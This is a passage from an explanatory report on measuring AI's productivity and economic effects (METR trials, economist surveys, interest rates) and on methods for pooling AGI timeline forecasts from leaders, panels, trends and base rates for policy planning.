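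Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. In preliminary experiments, AI working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation that the projects required. An automatic test that checks only the core could pass such work even though the project would not accept it.

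Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour that a task was expected to take when they could use AI. Counting lines would therefore have suggested a large gain in productivity, even though the tasks were taking longer.

The trial is weak evidence about programmers in general because it involved only 16 people, all working in a setting that favoured human experience. Becker and colleagues think AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment they cite, programmers using AI finished a simple web server in 56% less time.

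METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Some programmers used several AI agents at once while working on something else, so nobody knew exactly how long each task had taken. The true speed-up is probably larger than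 METR measured, but METR can't tell from this trial how much larger.

Asking people directly gives much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. If a researcher uses AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but nobody much needs the display, the gain in speed is large and the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

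Even the lower figures are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew that the programmers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

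### What economists expect from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked experts to forecast AI's effect on the whole American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 who work on policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

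Three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents do. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people.

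On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of being judged the best match, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents also forecast economic outcomes, first overall and then assuming a given scenario came true. The table shows median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% at the time.

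| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts disagreed even when they assumed the same capabilities. Under the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while economists expected 3.5%, which would double it in about 20. AI experts also expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and expected workers to receive 40% of national income instead of 45%. Both groups expected far less change than some researchers consider possible. Davidson, for instance, has explored growth of around 30% a year.

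Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI by comparing the rapid and slow scenarios. But even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 6% unemployment in 2030. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so labor force participation can fall a lot while unemployment hardly changes.

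The economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers had. This is a strong argument for modest growth in 2030. By 2050, companies in the rapid scenario would have had about twenty years to adopt cheap, reliable machines that outperform people at most tasks. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, so if AI spread at that pace, much of its effect on growth would come after 2050. But an economist who expects AI to spread much faster than electricity did, and still forecasts only 3.5% growth, must think something else will hold growth back.

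One possible explanation is Baumol's cost disease. If AI makes some products very cheap but people still have to provide others, such as nursing care, spending shifts towards those others, and slow progress in them limits growth in the whole economy. But in the rapid scenario robots can also assist in any home, so little would remain that only people could do. Karger and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the survey's prominent display of past growth rates may have drawn respondents towards them.

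The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that experts disagree mainly about AI's capabilities rather than its effects. Karger and colleagues also tested this by dividing the total variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into three parts. Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84%, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%.

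The contrast is probably exaggerated. The calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expected slow progress and another expected moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counted as disagreement about effects. Two people could also imagine quite different AI systems when they read the rapid scenario. But economists and AI experts gave different answers about the same scenario, so better forecasts of capability wouldn't settle the disagreement.

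### What the 2026 data show

AI is spreading quickly by historical standards, but most firms still don't use it. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, when the Census Bureau asked the same question each time. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in under five years. It could happen sooner, because adoption usually speeds up in the middle. The Census figure is lower than Anthropic's figure of 40%, which is for employees, partly because the Census counts a small café as much as a large bank, and because staff can use AI without their employer adopting it.

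In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. We would expect this pattern if the J-curve is right, but also if the agents aren't worth much. The share also wouldn't rise if firms that had already reported some effect made larger gains.

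Gains should show up first in software, where the data are more detailed. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A bottleneck could explain the gap between coding and releases. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and coding is 36% of the work needed for a release, the formula at the start of this section gives 1.3 times as many releases. But AI makes it easy to write more code than a task needs, so the true gain in coding speed may be smaller than 180%.

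The lack of a matching rise in downloads is a bigger problem for optimists. People have limited time to try new software, so 30% more releases may mean more programs that few people use. There may still be some benefit, because downloads don't capture improvements to software that people already have or programs that a company writes for itself.

Effects on employment are similarly hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had earlier found a decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that effects on productivity and employment are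 modest in official data compared with experiments, probably because organisations adjust slowly.

### Which measure tracks usefulness?

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than you would expect from the data on profits and downloads, and faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected in 2025. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than the number of users or lines of code, because customers had to give up something else to pay for AI. Revenue is especially informative when companies renew large contracts after a year or two of use.

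But customers can be wrong about how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have paid for it. Companies also buy AI to experiment with it or because they fear falling behind. Revenue can also understate usefulness, since many people use AI for free and competition can force prices down while the product improves.

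A company's revenue can also grow elevenfold while national growth barely changes, if that revenue is still a small share of the economy. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 0.2% of American output. Even if all its customers were American and gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be well under 1% of output.

Epoch AI measured the work more directly by examining code that contributors added to OpenAI's Codex programming tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced programmer would need to reproduce the code unaided. On a small but growing share of days, they estimated that one person's contribution for the day would have taken more than 24 hours. This is evidence of a speed-up at a company with strong reasons to use AI well, but it measures only the effort saved, not whether the code was needed.

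The right measure depends on the question. Revenue helps predict how much AI companies can invest, and coding activity shows how widely programmers use AI. For AI's effect on living standards, the relevant measure is how much people produce per hour of work, counting only what others value. That measure is slow and noisy, and the J-curve suggests it may be misleading for years.

### Interest rates as a forecast

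Financial markets offer a way to infer what investors expect without waiting for the productivity data. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). In the standard economic model of saving, it is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies.

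People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either ten times richer or dead in twenty years, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings. If investors expect transformative AI, long-term real rates should therefore rise, whether they expect it to go well or badly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. Since long-term rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

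The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds has since risen, from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to around 2.5% in mid-2025. But government borrowing and central-bank policy also affect rates, so this isn't clear evidence that investors changed their minds about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were few major releases, and other news moves bond prices every day.

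One objection is that most bond traders may never have thought seriously about AGI. Few of those who have thought about it can correct the price, since betting against thirty-year bonds can lose money for years before it pays, and nobody can collect the winnings if humanity dies out. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that a trader could profit much sooner, as soon as other investors change their minds. This is true, but the trader still has to guess when that will happen.

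The model also treats everyone as sharing in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs and enrich the owners of computers, they may save more, which would lower interest rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if AI proves to be an ordinary technology. A change in rates could therefore come from several different beliefs about AI, and some of their effects would partly cancel out.

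Even if the model is right, interest rates respond weakly to a moderate chance of explosive growth. Suppose that *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, there is no risk of extinction, and consumption normally grows 2% a year. A thirty-year bond then yields 3%. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 10% after ten years, the yield would be 8.3%. If they gave this a 20% chance, the yield would be only about 3.6%, and with a 5% chance it would be about 3.1%. This is because the bond's price averages over possible futures and gives more weight to those where growth stays low, since investors value the bond most in them. Low interest rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but they can't show whether investors give it a 5% chance or none.

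## Combining the sources into one estimate

A government or company that has to plan for AI needs one probability, or at least a narrow range, even when leaders, panels, trends and base rates disagree. Suppose a ministry planner wants to estimate the chance that AGI, as the expert panel LEAP defines it, will exist by the end of 2033. The planner can restate the sources' claims in the same form, decide how much weight to give each one, adjust for evidence the sources share, and pool the results. The planner's numbers are invented for illustration, except those taken from named sources.

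### Putting the claims in one form

A usable claim has a threshold, a date and a probability. The LEAP experts' median forecasts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years from the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2033 is about 11%. The even spread is a guess, but a forecast for 2033 is more useful to the planner than a median date of 2050.

Demis Hassabis gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, but his threshold for AGI is looser than the panel's. The planner has to guess how often a system that met his threshold would also meet the panel's. If the guess is 60%, his forecast becomes a 30% chance of meeting the panel's threshold by 2030, and somewhat more by 2033.

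"AGI could be a few years away" can't be converted like this, because it states no probability. It may still be evidence.

### What a biased statement is worth

The value of a statement depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance that the speaker would say AGI is near if AGI *is* near, divided by the chance that the speaker would say so if it isn't. Then

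odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the planner starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that a company leader would say AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because of the leader's incentives and prior beliefs. Hearing the leader say so multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises only to 14%.

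Suppose a cautious engineer would say the same thing in 60% of the worlds where AGI is near and 10% of those where it isn't. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability rises to 40%. The engineer would miss more real cases than the leader, but is much more informative because the engineer would rarely say this if AGI weren't near.

A leader's silence would change the estimate more than a leader's enthusiasm. In this example, the leader has a 10% chance of staying silent if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't, so silence would cut the planner's estimate from 10% to under 3%. A leader who unexpectedly gives a much later date therefore deserves more attention than one who repeats an early date. Someone who said in 2024 that AGI was near would probably say so again in 2026 whether or not it is, so the repetition adds almost no evidence.

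Nobody can measure the 90% or the 60%, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If the leader had an 80% chance of making the statement even when AGI isn't near, the estimate would rise only to 11%. If that chance were 30%, the estimate would rise to 25%. Past statements give a little evidence about how likely such false alarms are. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky both expected far too much in the 1960s, so false alarms from prominent insiders are not rare.

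Actions that hurt a company's business, such as delaying its own model, can have a higher likelihood ratio than its leaders' statements, but not much higher if they mainly show that the leaders are sincere.

### Counting the same trend three times

If statements from three company leaders each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and are independent, together they would raise the planner's estimate from 10% to 27%. But if all three leaders founded AI companies because they already expected rapid progress, the second and third statements add little, and the estimate should stay close to the 14% that one statement would give.

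The same mistake is easier to make with sources of different kinds. Suppose the growth of AI's time horizons is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. A leader cites this growth in an essay, panel members read about it before they forecast, and a modeller extends it to 2033. If the planner treats these as three separate pieces of evidence, the odds rise 64-fold and the estimate goes from 10% to 88%, whereas counting the trend once raises it to 31%.

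Agreement among surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models is weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They argue that all three have moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods are not fully independent, because survey respondents and Metaculus users watched the same models come out. In another chapter, Sarma and colleagues rightly warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

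Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly additional sources lose value. A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate sources have errors that follow a bell curve, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. They are then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

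independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. A planner who has already read a dozen forecasts by people in the same circles will learn little from a thirteenth.

When sources agree but rely on separate evidence, the combined estimate can be more confident than any one of them. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each gives a two-thirds chance that the next flip will too. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and Laplace's rule gives three-quarters, which is higher than either expert's answer.

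The effect can be large when an event starts out unlikely. Imagine two forecasters who both started at 10%, saw different evidence, and ended at 31%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the rule for combining them: multiply their odds, then divide by the odds they both started from, so that the starting point counts only once. The combined estimate is 64%. If the two had seen the same evidence, it would be 31%. The planner therefore needs to know why the forecasters say 31%, and most published forecasts of AGI don't explain this well enough.

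### Pooling the estimates

When the overlap is large but unknown, some kind of average is a reasonable compromise. One common choice averages the logarithms of the odds:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability from source *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, the weights add up to 1, and *P* is the pooled probability.

Suppose a leader gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2033, a panel 10%, a model based on trends 35%, and a base rate 5%. The log-odds are 0.41, −2.20, −0.62 and −2.94. Their average is −1.34, which converts back to about 21%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 27.5%.

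| Weights: leader, panel, trend, base rate | Log-odds pool | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 21% | 27.5% |
| 40%, 20%, 30%, 10% | 32% | 37% |
| 10%, 50%, 20%, 20% | 15% | 19% |
| 20%, 20%, 50%, 10% | 28% | 32% |
| 10%, 30%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 15% |

The pooled figure depends more on the weights than on the formula. Changing the weights moves it from 10% to 32%, while changing the formula moves it by four to seven percentage points.

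A record of scored forecasts on similar questions would be good evidence for how much weight a source deserves. A leader would earn more weight by giving probabilities on dozens of dated questions and beating a panel on them, which no leader has done. The panel's weight should depend on its accuracy about AI, since success at forecasting elections or energy prices may not carry over. Backtests support trend models over a year or two, but the 35% also depends on a guess about which point on the trend counts as AGI, and no backtest covers that. The base rate deserves more weight if today's measurements are a poor guide to how much work remains.

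Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting AI expertise against forecasting expertise. They rate several kinds of signal, with compute trends rated high and specific timeline predictions low. But these ratings can't serve as weights, because they measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts dates.

Shared evidence is another reason to change the weights. If the leader relies mainly on the same trend as the model, the planner can give the two sources one of three equal shares, which lowers the pooled estimate from 21% to 15%. But the panel's members may have started from base rates. If they did, the panel and the base rates should also split one share, which returns the estimate to 21%. Correcting for only one overlap when both exist would bias the estimate.

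The leader's 60% may also be a poor number to pool if it is partly a sales pitch. The planner could instead pool the other three sources, which gives 13%, and then treat the leader's statement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the estimate to 18%. This seems better than averaging in a probability that the leader may not hold, though the ratio should be closer to 1 if the panel had already considered the leader's views.

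### Averaging probabilities or log-odds?

Log-odds pooling has a serious flaw, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. When outcomes exclude each other, their pooled probabilities don't add up to the pooled probability that one of them happens. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040, and another gives 10% and 40%. Both put 30% on the years 2031 to 2040. Pooling their log-odds gives 29% by 2030 and 71% by 2040, which implies 42% for those ten years, well above both forecasts. Averaging their probabilities gives 35% and 65%, which implies 30%, the same as both forecasts.

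Log-odds pooling is also sensitive to extreme probabilities. If the base rate in the planner's example were 0.1% instead of 5%, the pooled estimate would fall from 21% to 9%, while the plain average would barely move. This sensitivity improves the estimate when the extreme probability is based on good evidence, but makes it worse when that probability is overconfident.

One advantage of log-odds pooling over plain averaging is that if a new result doubles every source's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds. The planner therefore gets the same estimate whether they pool before or after the news.

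According to Tammet and colleagues, the right rule depends on what the numbers mean. Averaging probabilities is correct when the sources describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. For example, a planner might think there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI, and that AGI by 2033 has a 45% chance if they are and a 5% chance if they aren't. The overall probability is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 5% = 21%. Pooling log-odds would be a mistake here because 45% and 5% apply to different situations. Log-odds pooling is more defensible for the leader and the panel, who disagree about the same situation, but no rule is exactly right unless we know how their evidence overlaps.

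Some researchers then push the pooled forecast away from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. Random errors pull an average of probabilities towards 50%, and individual forecasters also hedge because each knows only part of what the group knows. Tammet and colleagues note that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. They cite, among other studies, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used data from more than 1,300 experts.

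Extremizing forecasts of AGI would be risky. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share, and AGI forecasters share a lot. The usual formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, even when the forecasters started from a different probability. In the earlier example, two forecasters each moved from 10% to 31% on separate evidence, and the right combined forecast was 64%. Multiplying their log-odds by 1.5, a typical way to extremize, would instead lower the forecast to 23%.

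### Should panels' forecasts be corrected upwards?

Panels have often underestimated AI's test scores, and a simple principle seems to require raising their probabilities of AGI as well. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, because someone who expects to raise their probability on average has a reason to raise it now.

Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. For example, if a forecaster is at 20% but sees a 60% chance of ending up at 40%, the average of their possible future estimates is at least 24%, so their current estimate should be at least 24% too.

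The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees an 80% chance that the next generation of models will be impressive, which would raise the estimate to 23%, and a 20% chance that it will disappoint, which would lower it to 8%. The forecaster will probably revise upwards, even though the probability-weighted average of the two estimates is still 20%. A forecaster who makes four small upward revisions in a row may therefore be forecasting well.

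Median years are even less suitable for this test. If someone thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, their median is always about six and a half years away, so the date they name moves a year later each year even though they haven't made a mistake or changed their mind. This could explain part of the recent drift in Metaculus's date without any bias among its users.

People who follow AI sometimes advise those who are updating slowly to jump straight to the view they seem to be heading for. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues against this advice, and recent history supports that argument. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus's median fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. Anyone who extended that decline at the start of 2025 would have expected even earlier dates. Instead, by February 2026 the median and the date for a 25% chance had both moved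 two years later, to 2033 and 2029 respectively. Sarma and colleagues still give the old figure of five years, so both their numbers and their definitions need checking.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates have also moved in both directions, as have LEAP members' forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point on its scale, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

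A reader can still correct someone else's forecast for a measured bias. The bias measured in panels is in their forecasts of test scores, and nobody knows how much of it carries over to AGI. Doubling the panel's odds as a rough correction would raise its forecast from 10% to 18% and, with equal weights, the pooled estimate from 21% to 24%. A small correction like this seems justified, but a planner who has already given the trend model more weight because panels underestimated the trend would be making the same correction twice.

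### Insiders, forecasters or a model of one's own

There is a theoretical argument for trusting the best source instead of pooling. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) considers someone who knows how reliable each source is alone but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses only one source. With more states or actions, the best strategy may combine several. However, these strategies guard against the worst possible correlation, and they require knowing how reliable each source is, which nobody knows for AGI.

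The main reason to defer to insiders is that they know the most about the next models. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders among the "most right" about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that AI will progress more slowly than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years". Deferring to insiders makes more sense if AGI needs only larger versions of the systems they are building, because if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, they know little more than anyone else about when it will come.

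One reason to prefer proven forecasters to insiders is that insiders have no comparable record of accuracy. But proven forecasters also disagree with each other. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by the late 2040s. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an exceptional record and much more knowledge of AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Their definitions were similar but not identical, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Even so, a preference for proven forecasters doesn't determine which of the two estimates to use. Samotsvety's members may have given earlier dates because they knew more about AI, or they may have studied AI because they already expected a lot from it.

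Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review, gives some weight to every group but mostly prefers to work out the question from the bottom up. Building a model lets the forecaster see which assumption matters most. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up current methods is enough, how fast AI will speed up AI research, and how quickly its effects will spread. They expect the best evidence on the first question to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If models trained at that scale still fail at unfamiliar reasoning tasks, the case for needing new methods will be stronger.

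However, a home-made model has no track record, and its author can adjust the assumptions until the answer looks sensible. Most people who build one also take their numbers from the experts they meant to avoid relying on. A model is therefore more useful for finding out what the answer depends on than for replacing the other sources. The planner could include its result as one source among several, with a low weight because it is largely untested.

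### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress can affect how fast it happens. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which speeds up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it down. Their main example is Moore's law, which the semiconductor industry used as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies that expected their rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it themselves.

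Suppose the chance of AGI by 2033 is 10% plus half of the probability a very influential forecaster publishes, because a higher forecast brings in more investment. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the true chance becomes 30%. The forecast is still too high, but by less than if publishing it had no effect. Only a forecast of 20% would be accurate once published.

Forecasts can also prompt actions that make them wrong, as Amodei's might if companies take his advice to slow down. A single unconditional date is therefore of limited use to a government that could change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies and levels of investment. The planner could ask for two probabilities of AGI by 2033, one if companies keep building at full speed and one if the leading countries agree to slow down. Unlike the pooled 21%, the gap between the two would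 help in deciding whether an agreement is worth pursuing.

### Acting before the forecasters agree

The planner often doesn't need a precise probability. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* should AGI arrive by 2033, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

Hiring a team to test AI systems might cost $10 million and prevent $200 million of damage. That is worth doing at any probability above 5%, and every estimate in the table is higher, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. A programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage needs a probability above 20%. The planner would go ahead with equal weights but not with half the weight on the panel. Better forecasting is valuable mainly for decisions like this one, where the threshold falls within the range of reasonable estimates.

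80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The experts' disagreement would be no reason to board. The comparison is a fair argument against ignoring a minority of experts, but passengers can usually take another flight at little cost, whereas preparing for AGI can be expensive.

Acting too late could do great harm. Sarma and colleagues mention dangerous systems released without safeguards and regulators improvising in a crisis. If AGI doesn't come until 2050, early spending on staff who can evaluate AI would still have been useful. But they also describe the harms of acting too early. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and premature rules can favour large companies over small ones or discourage research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that never happened. An argument from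 catastrophic risk can also justify almost any amount of spending if the loss *L* is large enough, so the planner should ask how much of that loss a measure would prevent.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers short of evidence can do more than ask experts for probabilities, and promotes other tools for handling uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues similarly favour measures that work tolerably well whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected route. They would base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, before its release if possible, and adjust labour policy as effects on jobs appear. Even adjusting labour policy in this way needs early work, because a government can take years to set up better unemployment insurance or retraining.

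For everything else, the planner can choose in advance which events should prompt a reassessment. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing when AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or when it automates more than half of AI research. They advise against committing to a fixed response to these events. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. People also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

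The planner can decide beforehand how much an event should change the estimate. Suppose the planner puts the chance of AGI by 2033 at 20%. The planner also thinks AI has an 80% chance of completing multi-week projects by the end of 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2033, and a 40% chance if it won't. The estimate should then rise to 33% if AI completes such projects in time and fall to 8% if it doesn't. Writing down both numbers makes it harder to treat a success as decisive and a failure as only a delay.

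A planner has to start some measures before a signal appears. If AI completed multi-week projects at the end of 2028 and AGI followed in 2030, the planner would have two years' notice. A training programme that takes four years to produce its first inspectors would have to start before that signal, based on a forecast that might be wrong.
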